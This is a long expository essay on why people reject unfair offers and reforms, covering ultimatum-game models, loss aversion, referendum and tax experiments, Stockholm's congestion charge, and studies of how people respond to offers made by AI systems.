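Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known mathematical account of refusal in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They assume inequity aversion, a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to avoid unequal payoffs. A person who receives *x* while the other player receives *y* has a utility of

*U* = *x* − *a* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *b* × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

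Here *a* is the weight a person puts on being behind, and *b* is the weight they put on being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is no larger than *a*. They also assume that *b* is below 1, so nobody would throw away money just to stop being ahead.

Take a pie of 10 and an offer *s* of less than half. The proposer keeps 10 − *s*, so the responder is behind by 10 − 2*s*. Accepting gives the responder a utility of *s* − *a*(10 − 2*s*), and refusing gives 0. The responder accepts if

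*s* − *a*(10 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, which means *s* ≥ 10*a* / (1 + 2*a*)

With *a* = 0, a person accepts any offer, as in the textbook prediction. With *a* = 0.5, the smallest acceptable offer is 5/2 = 2.5, and with *a* = 1 it is 10/3 ≈ 3.33. The threshold never goes above 5, however large *a* becomes, so everyone accepts an equal split.

The model reproduces the main pattern with one number per responder, but it conflicts with two of the findings above. The threshold for a pie of size *P* is *Pa* / (1 + 2*a*), which is the same share of the pie whatever its size. Larger sums should therefore not affect refusals, but they did in India. The model also implies that people accept every offer above half, since *b* is below 1, but the Au and Gnau often refused such offers.

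### Punishing bad intentions

People may refuse a deal because they think the proposer has treated them badly, not because they mind having less. Matthew Rabin modeled this idea in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993). In his model, players want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. They consider another player kind if their payoff is above the midpoint between the best and worst that player could have given them, and unkind if it is below.

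Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested the role of intentions with mini-ultimatum games, in which the proposer chooses between two offers. One was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder, and the researchers varied the other. Knowt's *The Ultimatum Game*, a set of unsigned student notes, reports that 44.4% refused 8/2 when the proposer could have offered 5/5, compared with 27% when the alternative was 2/8. *Ultimatum game* (Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan, 2023) describes the same difference without giving the figures. If only the final amounts mattered, people would refuse 8/2 equally often in every version. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, for example, anyone with *a* above 1/3 refuses it whatever the alternative.

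Rabin's measure explains only some of this. When the alternative is 10/0, an offer of 8/2 counts as kind because it is the better option for the responder, and responders seldom refused it. When the alternative is 5/5 or 2/8, the offer is the worse option for the responder, and it is equally unkind by Rabin's measure in both games. Yet responders refused it less often when the alternative was 2/8, apparently making allowances for a proposer who would otherwise have had to give away most of the money. Over a quarter still refused in that game, which suggests that many people also dislike the unequal result itself.

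Whether people refuse an offer also depends on what the proposer knows. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which proposers could choose not to learn how much the responder would get. Responders accepted almost every offer, even though the proposer's ignorance did not increase their payoffs.

### Other explanations for refusal

A responder who refuses 2 out of 10 loses 2 and makes the proposer lose 8, which is four units for each unit the responder gives up. If the offer is 4, the proposer loses only one and a half units for each unit the responder gives up. If people refuse in order to punish, they should stop refusing when it no longer hurts the proposer. The impunity game tests this by letting the proposer keep his or her share whatever the responder decides. Inequity aversion also predicts that people will accept in this game, because a responder who refuses 2 ends up 8 behind the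 proposer instead of 6.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people still refuse unfair offers when refusing can't punish the proposer. In 1995 Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick found that removing the power to punish raised the share of outcomes matching the self-interested prediction from 30% to nearly 100%. But Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues, in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), found that 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers in the impunity game, which also removes that power. This was about half the rate in their ordinary ultimatum game. These people gave up money without punishing anyone or making the result more equal. They were more likely motivated by pride or a wish to have no part in an insulting deal.

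Aleksanyan and colleagues try to explain refusals without appealing to fairness. In their model, the responder refuses in order to push the proposer towards a better offer, and does so only if the proposer has more to regret than the responder. This fits the mini-games, since a refusal might push a proposer towards a 5/5 split but is unlikely to push one towards keeping only 2. The model's predictions differ from those of fairness theories when one player is richer. In one version, a responder twice as rich as the proposer can hold out for up to two-thirds of the money, because losing the deal hurts the richer person less. A concern for fairness would lead the richer person to ask for the same or less. Aleksanyan and colleagues suggest testing this difference but report no such experiment. They would still have to explain why people try to influence a stranger they will never deal with again.

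Confusion is a weaker explanation of refusals. If people refused by mistake, practice should teach them to take the money. Güth and Kocher cite a study that pooled many experiments and found that players became less likely to accept low offers as they gained experience. In another experiment, people played 100 rounds with changing partners and quickly settled on equal splits. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that experience made no difference to refusals, which also counts against confusion. People who have refused typically tell interviewers that they meant to.

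Some refusals seem impulsive. Responders refuse fewer unfair offers when they have to wait before deciding, and more when they have very little time, although the effect of time pressure disappears with repetition.

### From two players to a group

In the ultimatum game, every responder has a veto, but in a group the effect of a refusal depends on the voting rule. Suppose 44% of people would refuse a plan, as in the mini-game with an equal alternative, and each person decides independently. If four flatmates all have to agree, the plan has about a 10% chance of passing (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.10). In a majority referendum with thousands of voters, it would almost certainly pass, and the 44% who opposed it would still be bound by it.

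Voting also makes refusal cheap. Someone who would gain $1,000 from a plan, and has a one in 100,000 chance of casting the deciding vote, gives up an expected one cent by voting no. But the vote is also just as unlikely to prevent an unfair result. For a plan that divides gains as in the ultimatum game, a Fehr–Schmidt voter votes no if

*e* > *p* × [*s* − *a*(10 − 2*s*)]

where *p* is the chance of deciding the result and *e* is the satisfaction of voting no whatever happens. With *p* = 1 and *e* = 0, this is the responder's choice in the ultimatum game. Lowering *p* alone changes nobody's vote. But if people get even slight satisfaction from saying no, a tiny *p* lets that satisfaction outweigh a large personal gain.

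Yamagishi's impunity game suggests that many people get such satisfaction. Others refuse on behalf of people like themselves. In the yes-no game, the responder has to answer without knowing the offer, and one study found that a few still said no. Güth and Kocher think they wanted to deter proposers from exploiting responders in general. If such motives are common among voters, high stakes may discourage refusal less in a referendum than they did in India, where each villager who refused gave up real money.

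Refusing a deal can also be pointless when other people are willing to accept it. In one experiment, responders competed for a deal that went to whoever had set the lowest acceptable offer, and proposers kept considerably more than half. A responder who held out for a fair share missed out on the deal without preventing an unequal split. Residents who expect a plan to go ahead anyway are in much the same position.

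People also care less about equality when it is impossible. In some three-person games, the proposer chose the size of the pie, two players received fixed amounts and the third got the rest. If the fixed amounts allowed an equal three-way split, proposers most often chose it. If the fixed amounts made an equal split impossible, they usually chose the largest pie. Equal treatment is also impossible in a school timetable, because the buses cannot serve every school at the most popular time. Families might therefore be more tolerant of unequal start times, but players in the games were dividing gains, while many of Boston's families faced losses.

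Responders also do little to protect other people's shares. In an experiment by Güth and Eric van Damme, each proposer split money with a responder, who could refuse the deal, and a third person, who had no say. Neither proposers nor responders seemed to care much about the third person, though a later experiment run through a newspaper found some concern. Voters' sense of fairness might therefore not stop a planner from winning a majority by treating a minority badly.

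Outsiders are sometimes more willing to act, as the civil-rights groups were in Boston. The 2006 study by Henrich and colleagues included a game in which an onlooker could pay to punish someone for keeping too much of a sum. Two-thirds of onlookers gave up a fifth of their own money to punish a person who had shared nothing. Around 28% did so among the Tsimané and the Hadza, and above 90% in two Kenyan groups. Punishment cost these onlookers a tenth of a day's wage, whereas a responder who refused for the sake of a third person would have lost their whole share.

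Many plans also bring no profit to whoever proposes them. Boston's officials would not have kept the savings on buses, so families had less reason to blame the timetable on greed, though they could still suspect favouritism. A computer that makes an offer doesn't benefit from the money either. If people refuse mainly to punish selfishness, they should resist such plans less than they resist laboratory offers that are just as unequal.

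Inequity aversion can still cause trouble, because people can compare themselves with one another. In the version of the Fehr–Schmidt model for larger groups, a person adds up how far he or she is behind each of the others, divides by the number of others and multiplies by *a*. Suppose a plan gives 50 households a gain of 8 each and another 50 a gain of 2. For a household that gets 2, the plan is worth

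2 − *a* × (50 × 6) / 99 ≈ 2 − 3.03*a*

This is positive for any *a* below about 0.66. A person with *a* = 0.5 would refuse 2 from a proposer who keeps 8, but would accept this plan because half the other households are no better off than theirs. The model assumes that people compare themselves with the whole group. A family that compares itself only with families at a better-treated school nearby would refuse, as in the two-player game.

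## Why do plans that change the status quo meet more resistance than their totals suggest?

In most ultimatum games, a responder who accepts an offer gains money and gives nothing up. A real plan usually changes arrangements that people already have, so it takes something from many of them even when it gives them more in return. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains why a planner can go wrong by adding up what people gain and lose. According to the theory, people judge a change more by its gains and losses from a reference point than by how much they will have in the end. The reference point is often the status quo, but it can be something people expect, such as the exam grade a teacher has predicted.

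Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In a simplified version of the theory, a person values a gain of *x* at *x* and a loss of *x* at −*λx*, where *λ* is the loss weight. A person with *λ* = 1 is not loss averse.

Suppose a plan gives every household a gain of 10 from better services and a loss of 7 from a longer journey to school. The net benefit is 10 − 7 = +3 per household. If households weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, the plan feels like 10 − 2 × 7 = −4, so every household may vote against it, even though all of them would be better off by the designer's measure.

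This result depends on people counting the gain and the loss separately. A household that gets a single bill, 3 lower than last year's, sees no loss. An hour on a bus is much harder to offset against a better library.

Loss aversion changes votes only when the same person faces both a gain and a loss, or the risk of one. If 60 households only gain and 40 only lose, weighing losses more heavily makes the 40 angrier, but the plan still wins 60 to 40.

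### How much more do losses count?

The average loss weight is close to 2. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The choice of estimate can change the result of the example, because households are indifferent to the plan at a weight of 10/7, or about 1.43. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists two earlier meta-analyses. One, of 17 studies of financial lotteries, found a weight of 1.31, which makes the plan feel like a small gain of 0.8. The other, of 33 studies of how consumers choose brands, found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, and both weights make the plan feel like a loss.

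Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a general principle. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that belief in it has persisted despite contrary evidence, and that the relative weight of losses and gains depends on context. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021) traces Gal's doubts to a well-known experiment with mugs, which he repeated as a graduate student in 2003. As usual, people who owned a mug valued it more than people who didn't. But his participants hardly seemed to care about the mugs, and he began to suspect that they kept their mugs or their money out of inertia. Defenders of loss aversion have replied with experiments in which people accept or reject a series of coin tosses with growing losses, and argue that loss aversion appears even when the sums are small.

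The dispute matters to a designer because the right response to resistance depends on its cause. If people dislike losing things, the designer should look for a plan with smaller losses. If they mostly don't want the effort of changing, it may be enough to make the change easier. In both cases, the existing arrangement has an advantage that the totals don't include.

### From a loss to a grievance

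People see a loss as unfair when they feel entitled to what they had and blame somebody for taking it away. Someone who drops a phone in a river has lost something, but nobody has wronged them. The Canadians who objected to a wage cut in Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's survey had no wages of their own at stake, so they were defending the employee's entitlement rather than avoiding a loss.

This sense of entitlement gives people who lose from a plan a stronger complaint than people who lose from its rejection. If a family's school has always started at 8.30, they can say that the district is taking something from them. Families who would have gained an 8.30 start under the new plan have a weaker complaint if it is rejected, because they never had that start time. This is so even if the old hours favoured wealthier neighbourhoods, as Boston's did.

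Entitlement can also widen the opposition, because neighbours who would lose nothing themselves may think that the district is breaking a promise.

### Rational voters can reject a plan that would help most of them

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that self-interested voters can reject a plan that would benefit a majority, because some of them don't know whether they will gain or lose. Resistance to a good plan therefore need not involve loss aversion or unfairness.

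In a group of 100 people, suppose that 40 know they will gain 0.2 each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 0.2 and 40 will lose 0.2, but nobody knows which. The plan would benefit 60 people and produce a total of 60 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2 = +4. But each of the uncertain 60 can expect

(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) / 60 ≈ −0.067

All 60 vote no and the plan fails. If everyone had known their own result, it would have passed by 60 votes to 40.

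Uncertainty can also help a plan pass. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 10 people are sure to gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but none of them knows who will lose. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.015, so everyone votes yes, and 70 people end up worse off. Those 70 are a majority, so they can repeal the plan once they see that they have lost, whereas people who reject a plan never find out who would have gained. Mistaken rejections therefore last longer than mistaken approvals, which favours the status quo.

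A comment in the same journal, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), uses the same model to argue that reforms may be more durable than the original paper suggests. Once a reform is in place, people move into the activities that benefit from it and then vote to keep it.

Fernandez and Rodrik wanted to explain the history of trade reform. In South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened the economy to trade against the wishes of businesses, which later became the policy's firmest defenders. This fits Fernandez and Rodrik's model, but loss aversion might also explain why businesses that had adapted to the new status quo defended it.

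If uncertainty is the problem, planning software can easily reduce it by telling each household how the plan would affect it. In the first example, this would turn a 60–40 defeat into a 60–40 victory, but in the second it would turn unanimous approval into a 70–30 defeat. Boston's reform was more like the second example, since the school board approved it unanimously before families learned their own schools' hours.

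### Laboratory votes on efficient taxes

The economists Steffen Kallbekken, Stephan Kroll and Todd Cherry tested whether people vote for a plan that clearly benefits everyone. Their experiments used corrective, or Pigouvian, taxes, which charge people for the harm their purchases do to others.

Cherry, Kallbekken and Kroll, in *The Acceptability of Efficiency-enhancing Environmental Taxes, Subsidies and Regulation*, describe an experiment run in 2011 with 95 people who cast 855 votes. Participants in groups of five bought units of an imaginary good at 38 tokens each. The first unit was worth 85 tokens to its buyer and the sixth was worth 40, so without a tax even the sixth was profitable to buy. But every unit bought cost the other four buyers 3 tokens each. If all five bought six units, each made 127 tokens from their own purchases, lost 72 because of the others' purchases, and ended up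 with 55.

A tax of 12 tokens per unit, equal to the harm that one unit does, makes the fifth and sixth units unprofitable. Everyone then buys four and makes 118 tokens before tax. Each buyer pays 48 tokens in tax and gets 48 back, because the group shares the revenue equally. The harm from other people's purchases falls to 48, so each buyer ends up with 118 − 48 = 70 tokens, a gain of 27%. Yet about half of the voters did not support the tax.

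Uncertainty about who would gain is a poor explanation, because all the buyers had the same costs and values. Confusion is also less likely, though still possible, because participants took a quiz on the rules and played five rounds before voting.

*Pigouvian Policies in the Lab* (Kroll, Cherry and Kallbekken, 2017) describes a larger experiment, in which 160 participants voted on a tax, a subsidy for units they did not buy, and a limit on purchases. Each policy had a full version, which raised payoffs by 27%, and a half version, which raised them by 18%.

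| Choice | Tax | Subsidy | Purchase limit |
|--|--|--|--|
| Full version rather than no policy | 47.5% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| Half version rather than no policy | 64.2% | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| Full version rather than half version | 60.8% | 80.8% | 56.2% |

If all these voters had formed a single electorate, they would have rejected the full tax in favor of no policy but easily passed the half tax. A planner who needed a majority would have had to settle for a gain of 10 tokens per buyer instead of 15, giving up a third of the available benefit.

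The votes on the tax also form a cycle. A majority preferred the half tax to no tax and the full tax to the half tax, but a majority also preferred no tax to the full tax. A planner could therefore have got the full tax passed by holding a vote on the half tax first, but not by proposing the full tax directly. The cycle would make sense if people judge a proposal by how far it is from the alternative on offer, but random errors may also have contributed, since the full tax fell only 2.5 percentage points short of a majority against no tax.

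Loss aversion does not explain why the subsidy was more popular than the tax. The subsidy paid people for buying less and then charged everyone an equal share of the cost, so it produced the same payoffs as the tax. Cherry and colleagues suggest that voters dislike coercion, and in their experiment the purchase limit, the most coercive policy, had the least support. But in the larger experiment the full limit got slightly more support than the full tax, so dislike of coercion can't fully explain the results. People's outlook on society made a bigger difference. About 62% of participants with egalitarian views supported the full tax over no policy, compared with 35% of those who favoured hierarchy, although both groups stood to gain the same amount.

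Kallbekken, Kroll and Cherry (2010), in *Pigouvian tax aversion and inequity aversion in the lab*, varied how equally participants got the tax revenue back and found that greater inequality reduced support for the tax. Voters' own payoffs did not fully explain their opposition. Because the researchers set the inequality themselves, this is better evidence that unfairness causes opposition than a survey of opinions about a tax.

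### Why surveys cannot settle what causes opposition

Surveys cover far more people than laboratory votes. A 2022 meta-analysis combined 89 datasets on public support for climate taxes and laws, with 119,465 participants in 33 countries. It compared 15 possible predictors of support using correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Predictor | Correlation with support |
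|--|--|
| Perceived fairness | 0.65 |
| Perceived effectiveness | 0.54 |
| Concern about climate change | 0.48 |
| Trust | 0.23 |
| Knowledge about climate change | 0.14 |
| Income | 0.04 |

Perceived fairness was the strongest predictor of support, with a correlation of 0.65. Statistically, it accounts for about 42% of the variation in support (0.65² ≈ 0.42). Support correlated much more strongly with whether people thought a policy distributed its costs and benefits fairly (0.73) than with whether they thought it was fair to them personally (0.17). This suggests that people's objections aren't only about their own bills.

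But the correlation does not show that making a policy fairer would make it more popular. People who dislike a tax for some other reason may call it unfair because that sounds better than saying they don't want to pay. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) cites a study in which people who expected to lose from road pricing rated it less fair and less effective than other people did. It also reports that in Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon, support for congestion charges had little or no relationship with wanting to reduce the gap between rich and poor. In KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, transport researcher Maria Börjesson says people who argue against the charges on behalf of the poor are mostly opposed to taxes and to the cost of driving.

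Distrust of the government may also influence both answers. Someone who expects the government to waste the revenue may both call a carbon tax unfair and oppose it. In his review of public attitudes, Malcolm Fairbrother attributes opposition to carbon taxes largely to political distrust. In the meta-analysis, trust had a weaker relationship with support than fairness did, but distrust may partly explain why a distrustful person rates a tax as unfair.

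To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change how fair a policy is and keep everything else the same, as Kallbekken and colleagues did with the tax revenue. Following the same city over time also helps, because it shows whether support changes when its supposed causes do.

### Stockholm changed its mind

The plan for Stockholm's congestion charge was deeply unpopular. The city's Social Democratic mayor had promised voters no road tolls, but after the 2002 election the Green Party demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government. The trial began in January 2006, and drivers had to pay to cross a line around the inner city. Traffic across the line fell by about 22%. That September, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge.

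Eliasson compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. The percentages leave out people who did not know how they would vote.

| Survey | Status of the charge | Would vote yes |
|--|--|--|
| 2004 | Planned | 43% |
| 2005 | About to start | 34% |
| 2006 | On trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Permanent | 68% |

The belief that the charge reduced congestion explains little of the change in support after 2004. In any one survey, people who held this belief were much more likely to support the charge. But the belief became only slightly more common in 2006, and by 2010 it had fallen back to about its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

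Self-interest does not explain the change either. Support among drivers who often paid the charge rose from 15% to 53%. Under Fernandez and Rodrik's theory, support should have risen among people who discovered that they had gained and fallen among those who discovered that they had lost, but it rose in every group.

Loss aversion is a better explanation. Suppose a driver values the time saved at 10 and pays a charge of 7. If losses count twice as much as gains, introducing the charge feels like 10 − 14 = −4, so the driver opposes it. Once the charge is in place, abolishing it would return the 7 but take away the 10, which feels like 7 − 20 = −13, so the driver opposes that too, even though their opinions about traffic, money and fairness haven't changed.

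Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, surveyed people in Gothenburg before and after the city introduced a congestion charge in 2013. They concluded that support rose mainly because of status quo bias, a preference for whatever arrangement is in place, and not at all because the benefits were larger than people had expected. Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing four cities. But the term "status quo bias" partly just names the change in attitudes, and could cover loss aversion, inertia or resignation to something that looks permanent. According to Eliasson, the share of newspaper articles in favour of Stockholm's charge also rose, from 3% to 42%, once the trial had started.

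People also remembered their own changes of mind poorly. In 2006, 29% said they had become more positive that year, but in a 2007 survey only 13% said they had become more positive in 2006. A designer who relies on people to predict or recall their feelings about a plan could therefore be badly wrong.

With a threshold of 50%, the plan would have failed in 2005 and passed in 2006. But the surveys were about votes, so they don't show whether people also came to think the charge was fair. Not every planner can copy Stockholm, because someone must have the power to impose a trial that most people oppose. Kroll and colleagues found that trial periods had only small effects in their laboratory votes. Gothenburg was still evenly divided after a year, according to KTH.

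Support fell again when the Stockholm authorities later revised the charge, according to the slides *Swedish congestion charges long term effects*. Drivers were used to the original charge by then, so a higher one would have felt like a new loss.

### Compensation

A designer can also ease the constraint by compensating people, and loss aversion suggests that the form of compensation matters. In the plan with a gain of 10 and a loss of 7, suppose the designer uses 5 of each household's gain to reduce its loss, for instance by paying for a faster school bus instead of a better library. The household now gains 5 and loses 2, so the net benefit is still +3, but with a loss weight of 2 the plan feels like 5 − 4 = +1 instead of −4. A plan that spreads its savings across the whole city, as Boston's did, leaves the losses as large as they were.

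In experiments and surveys, people's support for a tax depends partly on how the revenue is used. Kallbekken, Kroll and Cherry (2011), in *Do you not like Pigou, or do you not understand him?*, found that voters in a laboratory seemed more willing to accept a corrective tax when the revenue went to narrower groups. *A choice experiment on fuel taxation and earmarking in Norway* reports that most of a representative sample of 1,147 voters wanted lower fuel taxes, but that reserving the revenue for environmental measures substantially raised support, even though this is generally not the most efficient use of the money.

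In Gothenburg, the revenue from the congestion charge went to transport projects with low social returns, and support remained weak. Promising to spend money on something people don't value is unlikely to help.

Voters also have to believe that promised compensation will be paid. In Fernandez and Rodrik's first example, the 60 winners gain a total of 12 and the 40 losers lose a total of 8, so the winners could compensate the losers in full and still have 4 left. But once the plan is in place, the winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying. Voters who foresee this may reject the plan even though the promised compensation would cover all their losses. Paying people before the change takes effect would avoid the problem, but this is difficult when nobody yet knows who will lose.

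## Do people judge an unfair offer differently when an AI makes it?

In early experiments, people were more willing to accept a low offer when no person had chosen it. *When social outcomes aren't fair* (Blount, 1995) found that responders in the ultimatum game accepted low offers more readily from a random device than from another player. *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues, 2003) found the same for offers from a computer. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reviews later experiments, most of which had similar results. In one exception, by Torta and colleagues, responders rejected a computer's unfair offers more often than a person's.

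The usual explanation is that a coin has no bad intentions to punish, which should also help planning software that keeps nothing for itself.

But an AI differs from a coin in that somebody chose its goal and somebody may collect what it earns. Several recent experiments have varied who chooses the goal or who receives the earnings.

### Who receives the AI's share

Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, had people play against three kinds of algorithm: one that imitated human players, one that maximised its gains and one that came with no explanation. Participants generally treated all three like human opponents. But they were more willing to forgo higher payoffs when a person received the algorithm's earnings. Proposers may have offered more, which would be generous to that person, or responders may have refused more offers, which would punish that person.

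In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) looked at the two roles separately. They had 78 people at the University of Osaka bargain over 100 points, worth 40 yen each, for ten rounds. A third bargained with one another. Another third bargained with GPT-5.4 and knew that its points would not affect anyone's pay. The rest also bargained with GPT-5.4, but the points it earned could become another participant's pay.

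The game was longer than an ultimatum game. The second player could refuse the opening offer and make a counteroffer. If the first player refused that, he or she made a final offer. Each additional round multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

If both players care only about money, the first player can take nearly all 100 points at the last stage, when they are worth 100 × 0.6² = 36 to that player. At the middle stage, the second player therefore has to offer 60, which is worth the same to the first player (60 × 0.6 = 36), and keeps 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. So the first player can open by offering 16, and the second player will accept anything above that.

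Almost nobody offered so little. People offered other people an average of 41.7 points and offered the AI about 38. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 in 253 of its 260 opening offers. Responders accepted 85.3% of the offers below 50 from a person and 86.0% of those from the AI when nobody else could gain.

Responders refused about one in seven of the AI's offers of 40, even though refusing could not earn them more than accepting. Even a responder who refused and then won all 100 points at the next stage would have received only 100 × 0.4 = 40. Refusing could not hurt anyone either, because the AI's points were worth nothing to anybody. Some people similarly refused offers in Yamagishi's impunity game.

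When the AI's points could become another participant's pay, responders accepted 97.6% of offers below 50. Fu and colleagues think that responders did not want to take money from another person. But the researchers had deliberately told participants only that their own pay might depend on the AI's earnings, not that another person could lose money. Some participants may have thought this meant the AI they were bargaining with. If so, at the experiment's odds of one in two, accepting 40 would have been worth (40 + 60) / 2 = 50 to them, giving them a selfish reason to accept. The figures for each condition also come from only 26 people making several decisions each, so a few individuals could have accounted for much of the difference.

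*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment, with 2,905 people in its main part. ChatGPT made decisions for a real participant, who kept the earnings. In most conditions, the other participant gave two answers in each game, one to apply if a person was deciding and one if ChatGPT was.

Responders' lowest acceptable offer averaged 4.17 when ChatGPT made the offer and 4.12 when a person did. The difference is statistically significant, but at about 1% it would rarely change whether a deal goes through. People's treatment of ChatGPT differed more in other decisions:

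| Decision | With a person | With ChatGPT |
|--|--|--|
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Trusted the other side with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |

Letting people tailor ChatGPT to their own preferences did not reverse these losses. Participants who did not know whether they were dealing with a person or ChatGPT behaved much as they did towards people. These results suggest that a flatmate who sends an AI agent to negotiate the chores risks a slightly worse deal than one who negotiates in person, at least if the others know about it. Still, participants let ChatGPT make about 40% of their decisions when they had the option.

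### What people think is appropriate

People may refuse AI offers at about the usual rate and still hold AI to a different standard. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked representative samples to rate how socially appropriate various choices were, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what they thought others would say.

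For an ultimatum game, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to refuse each possible division of 10. On average, they considered it more appropriate to refuse an offer from a language model acting for a person than an offer directly from a person. The difference came from generous offers of 6 to 10, where refusing the model scored between 0.12 and 0.17 higher. For offers of 0 to 4, there was no reliable difference. People therefore seem to find it more acceptable to refuse a generous offer from an AI, but the result does not show that they think an unfair offer deserves refusal more when an AI makes it.

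People did hold AI to a stricter standard in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. A British sample of 1,153 people rated eight of the eleven possible splits as less appropriate when a language model made them than when a person did. The largest gap in ratings was 0.21, for the split that gave the recipient 4 out of 10. Participants still rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both the model and the person.

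A timetable that a district imposes without a vote is more like the dictator game than the ultimatum game, because families can't refuse it. They may judge it more harshly because software produced it, although in the experiment the model acted for someone who kept the rest of the money.

But when a language model refused an unfair offer on someone's behalf, people rated the refusal about as appropriate as one made by a person.

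### Refusing an offer to train the AI

A refusal can also influence future offers if the AI learns from it. Treiman and colleagues ran two online experiments with nearly 550 people in total. Each participant responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another person. The experimenters told some participants that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon with each offer as a reminder.

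These participants refused more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group. They might have done so only to get better offers in the later session, so the second experiment included a group whose answers would train an AI that only other people would face. That group refused unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves.

Refusing an offer cost participants little. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 had a 1 in 24 chance of costing them 15 cents, or about 0.6 cents on average. They may also have hoped that other people would train a fair AI for them in return. The experiment therefore shows that people will make a small sacrifice to influence an AI, but not how large a sacrifice they would make.

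This creates a measurement problem for anyone who trains planning software on people's reactions. Suppose 30% of residents would refuse a plan if they were only deciding whether to live with it, but 45% refuse when they know the software is learning from them. The software would estimate acceptance at 55% instead of 70%. With a threshold of 60%, it would discard a plan that could have passed. But the designer can also learn something useful from the extra refusals about which plans residents would like to see in future.

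### Why the results differ

In Treiman and colleagues' experiments, people did not refuse offers from an AI significantly more or less often than offers from a person. The newer experiments can be compared by who stood to gain from the AI's share.

| Experiment | Who gained from the AI's share | Reaction to low offers from the AI |
|--|--|--|
| Treiman and colleagues | Nobody specified | Refused about as often as a person's |
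| Fu and colleagues | Nobody | Accepted about as often as a person's |
| Fu and colleagues | Possibly another participant | Accepted more often |
| Dvorak and colleagues | The participant it acted for | Slightly higher minimum |
| Niszczota and Antoniou | The person it acted for | Refusal rated about as appropriate |

Adding a human beneficiary does not have a consistent effect. It was associated with more acceptance in Osaka and slightly less in the larger experiment, which used ChatGPT. This may be partly because participants in the larger experiment knew that ChatGPT was acting for someone else, while those in Osaka had to work out who might gain. The larger experiment also asked for separate answers for a person and for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged participants to treat the two differently.

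The beneficiary also cannot explain why older experiments found more tolerance of computers than of people, while newer ones with no beneficiary did not. Treiman and colleagues suggest that the human proposers were more vivid in the older experiments. In one, an actor sat across from the responder, whereas their own participants saw only the outline of a head. A low offer from a person in the room may cause more anger than one from a silhouette. If so, the older experiments partly measured the effect of facing a stingy person, and a plan from a distant planning office might cause little more anger than one from a computer.

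Computers have also changed since 2003, when a program that made offers was plainly following a script. Most people in the Osaka experiment used ChatGPT regularly, and they may attribute something like a motive to an AI that converses fluently. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people now see an emotional as well as a cognitive component in a machine's offer. That would make people less willing than before to excuse a computer's unfair offer, though none of these experiments compared old and new kinds of computer directly.

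Repetition might also matter, because refusing an offer in a repeated game can be a way to bargain for better ones. Fu and colleagues describe a study by Borthakur and colleagues in which people playing a repeated ultimatum game refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a person.

### An AI that divides money among other people

In all these games, the AI took one side of a bargain, whereas a planner usually divides things among other people and takes no share. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) tested this situation in an online experiment with 362 people. Most of them earned tokens by luck in a coin toss, by effort in counting zeros on a screen, and by talent in solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. A third party then decided how to redistribute the tokens within each pair.

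The third party was either another participant, who received a flat €10 regardless of the decision, or an algorithm. The algorithm chose with probabilities based on a survey of 506 people in Britain and Germany about which redistributions were fair. For example, if one person had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, the algorithm had about a 76% chance of leaving the tokens alone and about a 22% chance of splitting them equally.

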